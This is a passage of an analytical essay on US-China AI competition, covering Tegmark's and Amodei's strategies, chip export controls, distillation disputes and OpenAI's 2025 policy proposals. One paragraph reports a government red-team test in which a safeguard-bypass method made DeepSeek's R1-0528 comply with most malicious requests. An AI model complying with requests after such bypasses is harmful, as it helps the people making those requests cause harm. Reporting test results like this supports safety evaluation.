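- As chips and algorithms improve, ever smaller computers could train dangerous models. One reader expected enforcement to require inspections of private datacenters at first and eventually of home computers.

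The secret military project is the most serious problem for Tegmark's argument, because it undermines his claim that self-interest would be enough to make both countries hold back. A leader may take the risk if he thinks AGI is probably controllable, or if he fears a rival's AGI more than an accident. Another reader, Akash, asked whether any evidence about China would lead Tegmark to support an entente. Tegmark named none, and repeated that both countries would hold back out of self-interest once their leaders understood the danger.

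Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute share Tegmark's fears but start with an agreement instead. They propose a coalition, led jointly by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research while leaving safe, existing applications alone. Verification is a key part of the design because the two governments do not trust each other. Their proposal deals with secret projects more directly than Tegmark does, but needs far more cooperation.

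### Loss of control or lasting dictatorship

A reader called Noosphere89 thought the whole dispute depended on whether losing control of AI is more likely, or worse, than a permanent dictatorship. He put Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from AI at 5–25%, and guessed that Amodei would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism, if nobody acted to prevent it, at more like 50–75%. Someone with those beliefs has good reason to want democracies to move quickly on AI.

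Another reader noticed that the two risks are connected, because a human dictator can only rule through AI that humans still control:

P(lasting dictatorship) = P(lasting dictatorship, if people keep control) × P(people keep control)

Suppose two people both think there is a 60% chance of dictatorship if people keep control of AI. The one who is 90% confident that people will keep control would put the overall risk at 54%, and the one who is only 20% confident would put it at 12%. Their estimates differ because they disagree about the engineering problem of keeping AI under control, though they may seem to disagree about dictators.

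Tegmark replied that even people who fear dictatorship far more than extinction should not build AGI without a convincing plan to control it. The great powers could keep developing controllable tools and deter each other as they do today. But this works only if both hold back. As one commenter wrote, a country could rationally race despite a high risk of losing control if it felt sure its rival would race anyway.

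Made-up numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose that for Americans, AGI under democratic control is worth 100, mutual restraint 90, AGI under the Chinese government 20, and loss of control 0. Suppose also that America wins if it races, and that whoever builds AGI has a 50% chance of losing control of it. Racing is then worth 50 on average. Holding back is worth 90 if China also holds back and an average of 10 if China goes ahead, so America should race if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to go ahead. If China is certain to go ahead, racing is better even when the risk of losing control is 90%, because it is worth 10 on average and holding back is worth 2.

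This changes if the race itself adds to the danger. Suppose the risk is 90% in a race, but 40% if China builds AGI alone and with less hurry. Racing is then worth 10 and holding back is worth 12, even though China is certain to go ahead. Tegmark's claim that competitors will cut corners therefore matters at least as much as his claim that control is hard.

### Whether a rival would take the bargain

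Even if the coalition kept control of its AI, its adversaries would have to prefer the bargain to every alternative. A rival government would need to believe that it could not catch up, and that the coalition would keep its promises after the rival had stopped competing and could no longer object. It would also have to expect to survive the deal, which is probably the hardest part, because the coalition would be promoting democracy and giving dissidents tools that their rulers could not block. Ordinary Chinese people might gain a great deal, but the Communist Party would be accepting a serious threat to its rule in return for medicine and economic growth.

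The early nuclear age offers a rough precedent. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would give up its bombs once an international authority controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet Union refused. It did not attack, but it had already stolen American designs, and it sped up its own program and tested a bomb in 1949.

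Chinese companies may have done something similar. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that Chinese labs stayed close to the frontier by exploiting loopholes in export controls and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has a stake in this claim, since it loses money when rivals copy its models. The company estimated that American models were at least several months ahead, and thought that better policy might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. China has not refused the bargain, because no coalition has yet offered it. But a lead of several months gives a major power little reason to stop competing, and copying models would require China to give up much less than surrendering would.

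A military strike is less likely, because it could start a nuclear war. However, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei worried that powerful AI could find nuclear submarines, manipulate nuclear weapons operators or attack the satellites that detect launches. He was warning democracies not to rely on their nuclear deterrent, but leaders in Beijing or Moscow who believed him would have a reason to consider a strike, or perhaps to sabotage datacenters, before the coalition's AI became good enough to do this. The danger would be greater if they expected the American lead to be decisive.

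### January 2026: limits on what democracies may do

In 2024 Amodei had written mostly as if autocracies were the danger and democracies the remedy. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, keeps much of the plan, arguing that democracies should withhold chips from China, give AI to their armed forces and form a coalition strong enough to contain autocracies. Zvi Mowshowitz's reply, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. That is fair on China, but Amodei now ranks democracies with advanced AI second only to the Chinese Communist Party among the actors he worries about, ahead of other autocracies with large datacenters and of AI companies like his own.

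Amodei's reason was that repression has always needed many people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a secret police force has a limited number of officers to listen to calls. AI could remove those obstacles for an elected government as well as for a dictator. He compared AI in the hands of democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He proposed that democracies use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

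He applied this rule to four uses of AI. He called mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own people "bright red lines". He considered fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy harder cases, because a democracy might need them to defend itself. He asked for great caution with both, and for oversight, possibly by courts or legislatures, so that a handful of people could never command a drone army alone. He wanted democracies to limit themselves first and then use that precedent to build an international taboo, and he suggested that some abuses should count as crimes against humanity.

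The limits address an objection to the entente from some of Tegmark's readers, who doubted that the United States would remain a democracy if a president controlled superhuman AI. If it did not, the coalition would have lost its purpose despite winning the contest.

Amodei also became more worried about a lasting lead. In 2024 he thought AI would probably help build better AI, but the effect would be smaller than people imagine. By January 2026 he feared a "runaway advantage", in which the leader's AI designs its successor and nobody can catch up. That possibility makes a temporary lead more valuable, which strengthens the case for the entente if democracies can keep control. It also gives China a stronger reason not to let America gain that advantage first.

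His offer to autocracies became less attractive because he gave their ruling parties little reason to expect that they would survive a bargain. He supported helping democracies use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and raised the possibility that autocracy is not an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists.

### June 2026: a coalition with entry requirements

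In June 2026, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which set out rules for the coalition and proposed new regulation of the labs. He also described the coalition's military purpose more vividly. He wrote that a virtual country of 100 million geniuses could assign 10 million to military strategy, 10 million to making drones and 10 million to designing weapons, and that a nation three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

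Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would also defend one another, coordinate their safety rules, spread AI's economic benefits, and cooperate if AI caused mass unemployment. The coalition would begin with democracies, then admit "less naturally aligned" countries willing to meet its standards, and ideally grow to include the whole world.

The 2024 plan had also offered benefits to a growing number of countries, in exchange for supporting a strategy to promote democracy. By June 2026, membership depended mainly on how a government uses AI. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei proposed for the United States, which included putting autonomous weapons under the oversight of courts or legislatures and banning their use at home. A monarchy could in principle join without holding elections, though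 in practice it would need judges who could overrule the king.

The United States would not have met the entente's standards, because one of the safeguards Amodei listed was closing the loophole that lets American agencies buy personal data from companies and analyse it in bulk, which he said was still legal. He did not explain who would judge whether a member met the standards, or what would happen if the United States, which designed most of the chips, failed to meet them.

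The coalition that the Trump administration has built is close to the first step of Amodei's entente, but it is less demanding and lacks the promise to promote democracy. According to Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve ‘Pax Silica’ Through AI*, it brought together Israel, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain to protect supplies of everything from critical minerals to AI infrastructure. Singapore, where one party has governed since 1959, belongs because of its place in the supply chain.

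Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objected that even Amodei's wider coalition leaves out the countries that matter most for safety. He argued that an engineered virus would spread across borders regardless of membership, and that inspectors need access wherever the risks are, not only in allied laboratories. He pointed out that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the IAEA's inspections were designed for rivals as well as allies. He wanted the United Nations to start work on verifying frontier AI, with the countries most exposed to the risks helping to write the rules.

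He is right about the risks that cross borders, but the approach he prefers has a poor record. As he acknowledged, negotiations on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. A small coalition can agree on chip exports much faster than the United Nations can reach agreements, but it cannot inspect laboratories in non-member countries such as China.

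### September 2026: slowing down

Amodei later changed his mind about speed. "Scaling quickly" had been part of his strategy in 2024, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. He now considered building too fast reckless, which brought him much closer to Tegmark on this point. He still warned that not building AI at all could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

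A coalition can slow down and keep its lead if the lead is long enough. If it is 18 months ahead, it could spend six months on safety and still be a year ahead. With a lead of only several months, it would soon have to choose between staying ahead and taking more care, unless China slowed down too. In a passage quoted in CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic says a joint slowdown would require well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each lab to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

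Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He proposes that America threaten to restrict trade to get an agreement that slows both countries. This is still coercion, but the aim is mutual restraint, and China would not have to give up competing. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is part of early research on how the two countries could check each other's promises. A verified slowdown would need China's consent near the beginning, whereas in Amodei's 2024 plan that consent came last, after the coalition had won.

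## Amodei's case for chip export controls, January 2025

Blocking rivals' access to chips was one step in Amodei's entente strategy of October 2024. He made one extended argument for it across two texts in January 2025. On 6 January, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) published the op-ed *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* in the Wall Street Journal, urging the incoming administration to tighten the limits on chip sales to China. Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser during Trump's first term.

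Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model about as good at reasoning as OpenAI's o1, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. DeepSeek had reported a training cost of only $5.6 million for V3, the model R1 was built on. Many people concluded that China could build leading models cheaply and with few chips, which would make the controls pointless. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls were "even more existentially important" than a week earlier.

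### Why cheaper models need more chips

Amodei began with scaling, the tendency of models to improve as developers spend more on training them. In his hypothetical example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. Researchers also keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power. An idea that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of training the 40% model to $5 million.

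Amodei thought that companies that found a way to train models more cheaply would still spend at least as much on chips, because a smarter model is worth so much that they would put all the savings into training one. He also argued that efficiency techniques spread to other companies, and that a company with a million chips gains more from them than a company with 50,000. He considered DeepSeek's engineering impressive but thought it would not make up for a shortage of chips once American labs had adopted it too.

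Amodei also argued that DeepSeek's low cost was normal. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality fell about 4x a year, so matching the American models of a year before should cost a quarter as much. V3 was weaker than those models by a factor of about 2 on the scaling curve, so a model like it would have cost half as much even at the old prices. Together, the two factors put V3's expected cost at about an eighth of theirs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model of mid-2024, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $40 million, the expected cost of V3 was $5 million, very close to what DeepSeek reported.

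The result depends on some rough inputs. By Amodei's dates, DeepSeek trained V3 seven to ten months after Anthropic trained Sonnet, and over that period the trend would make a model 4.5 to 6.3 times cheaper, not 8 times. The 4x-a-year rate was also a guess. In 2020 his team had estimated 1.68x a year from better algorithms alone. At that rate V3 should have cost about $12 million, which would make DeepSeek's achievement a real surprise. But he had good reasons to think progress had sped up since then, and the 2020 figure didn't include gains from better hardware.

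The $5.6 million also covers only the final training run. Gregory Allen, an AI policy analyst, told a House committee that the figure excluded hundreds of earlier experiments and the later fine-tuning, so it was unfair to compare it with American companies' total costs. Amodei made the same point and thought DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from American labs'.

Amodei explained R1 separately. Labs had recently begun to add a second stage of training, in which a model practises reasoning on problems with checkable answers. They had spent so little on this stage that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and several companies could reach a similar level. Amodei expected this to "rapidly cease to be true" as the leaders spent hundreds of millions and then billions. That forecast has not held up well, since Chinese labs were still close behind in 2026, though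 Anthropic has its own explanation for how they kept up.

### A bipolar or a unipolar world

Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026–2027. Several American companies would have that many chips. If China had them too, the world would be bipolar, with a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" on each side. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, and the world would be unipolar, at least temporarily. China's own factories could not make up for the missing chips, because Huawei's chips were much weaker than Nvidia's and Huawei made too few of them. Amodei therefore considered well-enforced export controls the most important factor in whether the world became unipolar or bipolar.

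Amodei did not think that the balance would be stable if China and America had equally capable AI. He argued that China could direct more talent, capital and attention to military uses, and that its large industrial base might then help it take a commanding lead in everything. This makes the bipolar world more frightening, but it also weakens the case for the unipolar one. If industrial capacity matters enough to turn equal AI into Chinese dominance, it should also limit how much dominance America can get from better AI. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told senators in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that China's manufacturing and defence industries were more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity more than 200 times as large.

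Besides his two worlds, Amodei also leaves out a third possibility, in which China has a moderate number of good chips and its models stay some months behind. The situation in late 2026 looks most like this third possibility.

Amodei's case depends as much on when AGI arrives as on the number of chips. Soon after the essay, he gave an interview to Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. He conceded that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years but called that "almost irrelevant", because he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. If AGI arrived in 2040 instead, the controls would have given China both a reason to build its own chip industry and enough time to finish it before then.

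Amodei's certainty about the date varied. According to the op-ed, AI would "likely" be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027. After the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Anthropic wrote that a country of geniuses could "possibly" arrive by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. A government can reasonably restrict trade based on a possible outcome, but it should also consider what the restrictions will do if the forecast is wrong.

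### Whether a short lead can last

Amodei thought a unipolar world might not last. But because AI can eventually help build smarter AI, he saw "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead could become a durable one. He and Pottinger had sounded more confident in the op-ed, writing that gains in AI would likely compound, so whoever advanced most over the next four years would be in a much stronger position for decades.

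Three months earlier, in a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei had expected this effect to be smaller than people might imagine, because extra intelligence has diminishing returns. The footnote does not flatly contradict the later texts, because it mainly concerns the speed of science outside AI, where other factors limit progress. He still expected AI itself to keep getting smarter quickly. But a small effect is a weak reason to expect a lead lasting decades. If returns diminish, the leader gains less from each new advance, while its rival catches up on the earlier advances that mattered most.

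Even strong compounding may not lengthen a lead. If a Chinese lab follows exactly the same path as an American lab 12 months later, the difference in ability between their newest models grows once AI speeds up the American lab's research. But the Chinese lab gets the same boost a year later, so it still reaches every milestone 12 months late. For the delay to grow, the American lab needs something its rival lacks, such as more chips. The delay shrinks if the Chinese lab can copy the American lab's models. Even if the delay stays the same, the United States could use those 12 months to do something that China cannot undo, which creates the danger of a military confrontation.

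Anthropic relied on the gap in chips in its May 2026 paper on 2028. More compute lets a lab run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and AI that does research speeds up this cycle. This argument is better than the January essay's because it explains why the follower would fall further behind. It also makes the case for a durable lead depend even more on the controls working.

Amodei described a more modest aim when he spoke to Schneider. He thought a lead of more than two years was not feasible, but that America could spend perhaps six months of a shorter lead making its own AI safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were evenly matched, each would be afraid to pause. He saw export controls as the best way to get this lead, because the alternative was for American labs to build faster, with less time to be careful. He hoped America would then negotiate international rules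 from a position of strength. He said the plan could not be just to "crush our adversaries", which he doubted would even work.

Buying time for safety work is a stronger case for export controls than the hope of a lasting lead, and people who don't want lasting American dominance can still accept it. But the argument works only if American labs and the government spend the extra months on safety, and nothing in either January text would have required them to.

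### What China could still have

In a footnote to his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei wrote that export controls were meant to prevent China and other authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, not to deny them AI's benefits in science, medicine and quality of life. Anthropic later called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement that used similar words about dominance and asked governments to pay more attention to the AI supply chain.

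A chip ban by itself cannot separate civilian from military uses, since people can use the same chips to search for cancer drugs or design missiles. Amodei told Schneider he would sell access to models instead. American companies would run the models on their own computers, rent them to Chinese customers for work on medicines or energy, and refuse requests about hydrogen bombs or finding nuclear submarines. He called this "a useful form of trade" and said it should happen.

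Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. Chhabra told the Senate that in September 2025 it also barred companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are based there. He explained that Chinese law can force such companies to share data and cooperate with the army and the intelligence services. He also asked Congress and the administration to consider industry-wide limits on Chinese companies' access to frontier models.

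The reasons for such a rule are serious, but it would end most of the trade that Amodei had offered as proof that China would still benefit. A drug company in Shanghai could buy neither the best chips nor access to the best models. Chinese patients might still get medicines discovered abroad, which is a real benefit but a much smaller one than he had described.

### Hiding a million chips

Critics of the controls pointed out that DeepSeek had evidently obtained chips anyway. Amodei replied that DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which cost about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. China would need several million, and each million would cost about $20 billion. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide even $10 billion, and that a million chips are physically difficult to move in secret.

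The 50,000 were reportedly a mixture of three models:

- H100s, which the United States had banned from the start, so someone must have smuggled them or used a shell company abroad. Amodei mentioned a figure of about 10,000 to Schneider.
- H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until the revision of October 2023.
- H20s, a weaker model for the Chinese market that was still legal.

Amodei argued that this mixture showed the controls were "actually working and adapting", because DeepSeek would otherwise have bought only H100s. That is partly fair, but if his figure is right, Nvidia could legally sell about four-fifths of the chips at the time, so the mixture is also good evidence that officials wrote the first rules badly.

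Smuggling has turned out to involve more than a few tens of thousands of chips. Anthropic's paper mentions federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people for diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If the charges are true, one group moved more than twice the value of DeepSeek's entire chip stock. The alleged amount is still far less than $20 billion, and prosecutors noticed the diversion.

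Chinese companies could also use restricted American chips without smuggling them. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on such chips in datacenters in Southeast Asia. American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so companies could rent them legally, and Amodei's point about the difficulty of hiding billions of dollars did not apply.

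Amodei had anticipated part of this problem. In the op-ed, he and Pottinger warned that China was using shell companies to set up datacenters in other countries. They proposed that such countries should get American chips only if their datacenters met verifiable security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts. They also wanted the government to track exported chips. Amodei was less concerned when Schneider asked about Chinese firms renting from American cloud companies. He reasoned that America could cut off their access instantly, while a chip in China can train one model after another. He thought such rentals would eventually have to stop, at least on a large scale. However, a customer that loses access still keeps any model it has already trained.

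The government acted on remote access in November 2026. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that new rules require overseas datacenters that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify their end users. Exporters also face additional licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion. A week earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that allegedly diverted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also rented computing power to Chinese companies from datacenters in Southeast Asia.

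### Nvidia's objection and the weaker chips

Hardly anyone in Washington wanted to sell China the best chips, so the argument was mostly about the ones just below them. One of these, the H20, was poor at training models but good at running them. In January 2025, Amodei wanted to ban its sale to China because the new reasoning models use so much computing power to work through problems.

The Trump administration changed its mind several times about chip sales to China. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. In July it told Nvidia it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, written in July, praised much of the administration's AI strategy but called strict export controls a crucial next step. On 2 December Chhabra thanked the administration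 for keeping Nvidia's new Blackwell chips away from China and asked it not to allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Six days later Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 and that the US government would receive a quarter of the proceeds.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared selling H200s to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison is hard to accept without also accepting his forecast, because most H200s will probably do ordinary commercial work, while a nuclear weapon has one use. But someone who expects AI to amount to a "country of geniuses" within two years, and thinks China would use it to dominate others, can reasonably worry about every large shipment.

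Schneider presented Amodei with Nvidia's counterargument that every chip it could not sell in China created demand for Huawei. On this view, continued sales would keep Chinese developers using American hardware and software and deny Huawei the revenue to improve. RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026) argued similarly against Amodei that America had encouraged its rivals to build their own infrastructure when it should have been "getting them hooked on ours".

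Chhabra replied that China's leaders would never accept such dependence, because their strategy is to become independent of foreign suppliers while making other countries depend on China. Some of Beijing's behaviour supports this. According to Brussels Report, China asked publicly owned computing centres in August 2025 to get more than half their chips from domestic producers, and Huang described Nvidia as "100% out of China". A government that turns away foreign chips it could buy will not depend on them for long. But Beijing did this after almost three years of American restrictions, and it might have trusted foreign suppliers more without the restrictions.

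So far Huawei has not grown as Nvidia feared it would. Anthropic's paper quotes an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chhabra had described a much larger gap, saying that the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones and that American companies made perhaps 100 times as many. Together those figures imply a ratio of about 400 to 1, compared with 25 to 1 in the later estimate for 2026. The two comparisons cover somewhat different companies and years, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. Either ratio supports Amodei's claim that Chinese chips would not catch up by 2027.

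Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) raised another objection, suggesting that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) used the same events to argue for smarter controls. Amodei denied that scarcity was the main cause of DeepSeek's ideas, since he thought it had not been much shorter of chips than American labs. This answer is plausible, but it makes DeepSeek's success weak evidence of how well the controls work. The real test of the controls would come when the leading labs had millions of chips.

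The shortage does seem to affect Chinese companies. In the op-ed, Amodei and Pottinger cited the head of a leading Chinese AI firm who called the embargo his main obstacle, and Anthropic reported similar complaints from other executives in its paper. An executive at a large cloud company said the effect of getting restricted American chips was "huge, really huge". Executives who want to buy more chips have a reason to say this, but they would be unlikely to want them if the chips made no difference.

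### The dispute over distillation

If Chinese labs were short of chips, they may have stayed close to American labs by training on the outputs of American models. Amodei set this possibility aside in January 2025 and took DeepSeek's account of its training at face value, but American officials now think this was the main way Chinese labs kept up.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how distillation works in practice. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen further. Once the American model has solved a hard problem, a Chinese team can reuse the solution as often as it likes. The researchers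 warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the strongest accusation in September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had used millions of requests to distill U.S. models, often through middlemen who concealed where the requests came from, and that distillation was the core of the companies' AI strategy and "not merely a supplement". They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the true cost of the data. If they are right, Amodei gave DeepSeek too much credit in his January 2025 calculation.

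However, part of the advisory is careless. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not release until August and September 2025. This mistake is a reason to want more evidence than the agencies' word, though it does not show that the accusation is false.

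A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered as well. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese open models.

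Distillation complicates the argument for export controls but does not refute it. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and it still takes computing power, so chip controls limit how much a lab can do with what it copies. But a lab that sells access to its best model may give away part of the lead the controls were meant to protect. Amodei called the controls the most important factor in whether China would have powerful AI in 2026–2027. If the American officials are right about distillation, how American labs guard access to their models may matter about as much as the controls.

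### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic updated the case in its May 2026 paper, which again described two possible futures. In the first, the United States closes loopholes involving smuggling, foreign datacenters and chipmaking equipment, stops large-scale distillation and promotes exports of American AI. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and China does not have similar ones until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington does not tighten the rules, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

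Anthropic's uncertain minimum estimate of the American lead in May 2026 was several months. If the lead was only that long, the second scenario is close to what already existed. Three and a half years of controls had not produced the lead that Amodei wanted, and Anthropic blamed gaps in the rules, smuggling and distillation. Anthropic may be right, but the controls could also have mattered less than it believes, and either explanation would fit a short lead. Chhabra had told senators that the important question was where America would be without the controls. That is the right comparison, but nobody can observe the answer. The best available test is whether Chinese labs fall further behind now that the government has restricted remote access.

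Anthropic no longer liked the word "race", because it suggests a finish line where one side wins for good. It described a continuing contest over the intelligence of models, their use at home, their spread abroad and political stability during the economic transition. This fits Amodei's remark to Schneider that America could be two years ahead at most, since a rival that close is still in the contest. But if the contest has no end, it is harder to say when the controls should stop, and Anthropic named no condition for lifting them.

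It also repeated the safety argument, with some evidence that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. When US government testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. These figures support keeping such labs from leading, but they are also a reason to share safety methods with them. Amodei told Schneider he would be happy to see DeepSeek copy such methods.

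In the paper's better future, American AI is the backbone of the world economy, and Chinese AI firms cannot compete for customers outside a small group of autocracies. This goes well beyond the limit Amodei set in January 2025. It would suit an American company that sells AI, but preventing Chinese military dominance does not require it, because a country could lose all those customers without losing any of its ability to defend itself.

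## OpenAI's proposals to the US government in 2025

OpenAI asked Washington for much more than Amodei, whose main request was to keep chips away from China. After Donald Trump won the presidency, OpenAI turned the themes of Altman's July 2024 op-ed into detailed proposals. It reduced the op-ed's call for global norms to a line about an American-led coalition on safety standards. It also asked for protection from state laws and freedom to train on copyrighted work, which Altman had not requested in the op-ed.

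### The Economic Blueprint and Stargate

OpenAI published its Economic Blueprint on 13 January 2025, a week before the inauguration. In the launch text, OpenAI (2025) warned that autocrats might shape AI. It also estimated that global funds had $175 billion waiting to be invested in AI projects, and said this money would go to "China-backed projects" if America did not attract it.

OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025) proposed that labs could volunteer to test their models with national security agencies. In return, they would get federal pre-emption, meaning federal rules would override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI also wanted freedom for models to learn from publicly available information, faster permits for power plants, and exports of frontier models to allies but not adversaries. Because private investors might not fund enough infrastructure, the government would commit to buying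 some of the output and help projects borrow. One proposal would have required labs to give public universities "meaningful amounts of compute".

OpenAI used the history of the car to argue for national rules. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of each vehicle with a flag, and OpenAI wrote that such regulation stunted the British industry while America built national highways and came to dominate. But Parliament abolished the walking escort in 1896, twelve years before Ford introduced the Model T. American states still license drivers and write most traffic laws, and the federal government has set compulsory safety standards for cars since the 1960s. OpenAI wanted to weaken the states' role in AI without replacing it with compulsory federal standards.

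The claim about the $175 billion is also weak. OpenAI gave no evidence that investors who could not find an American project would choose a Chinese one, and US rules in force since 2 January barred American investors from funding many Chinese AI companies.

On 21 January Trump announced Stargate with Altman, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investor SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the new company intended to spend $500 billion over four years on infrastructure "for OpenAI in the United States". The partners promised that the project would secure American leadership and provide "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies".

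The Stargate announcement contained no request to the government, but it presented one company's datacenters as part of national defence. GZERO Media wrote that Stargate appeared to benefit mainly OpenAI. It quoted Jack Corrigan of CSET, who said that OpenAI could use its control of operations to gain an advantage over other developers even if they got access. The partners did not promise the armed forces any of the capacity, though an army that relies on AI would want large computing clusters on its own soil.

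Stargate also weakened the case for public money that OpenAI had made eight days earlier. If private investors had $500 billion for one company's datacenters, a lack of capital was not holding American AI back. Elon Musk doubted that they had the money and claimed that SoftBank had secured less than $10 billion. Altman said Musk was wrong.

### The March submission

The Trump administration then invited proposals for a federal AI Action Plan. Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, replied on 13 March. By then DeepSeek had released R1, and Lehane described the threat more sharply than Altman had in the op-ed. He wrote that China's Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and described the American lead as "not wide" and "narrowing". He warned that Beijing could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models or hand over users' data.

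Lehane listed China's power to command energy, talent and money as a strategic advantage. He said China also benefited from AI laws in American states and copyright rules in democracies. He wanted to protect people's freedom to use AGI both from autocratic powers and from "layers of laws and bureaucracy". Altman had contrasted democracy with autocracy, and Lehane used the same contrast to argue against particular US regulations.

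He counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year, and argued that states can enforce such laws more easily on American companies than on Chinese ones. He proposed that companies that volunteered to work with the Commerce Department get protection from liability and from state laws on the security of frontier models. As an example of such state legislation, he cited California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans, and which the governor had vetoed six months earlier.

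OpenAI has a reasonable case for national rules. Fifty different tests for the same risk would waste effort, and states lack the classified intelligence needed to judge, for instance, how foreign spies might steal a model. But the figure of 781 bills exaggerates the problem, because it covers every bill related to AI, while the pre-emption Lehane spelled out concerned only frontier security. He also did not estimate how long state laws would delay a model. A one-week delay would hardly matter to a country with a lead of several months. Relief from lawsuits and paperwork, however, would help OpenAI even if China had no AI industry. Companies would get this relief for taking part, and Lehane did not say they would lose it if their models failed a test.

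American law permits some unlicensed copying as "fair use", and courts were deciding whether this covers the training of AI models. Lehane's most dramatic claim was that if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". He asked the government to weigh in on litigation where necessary and to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their rules on American firms.

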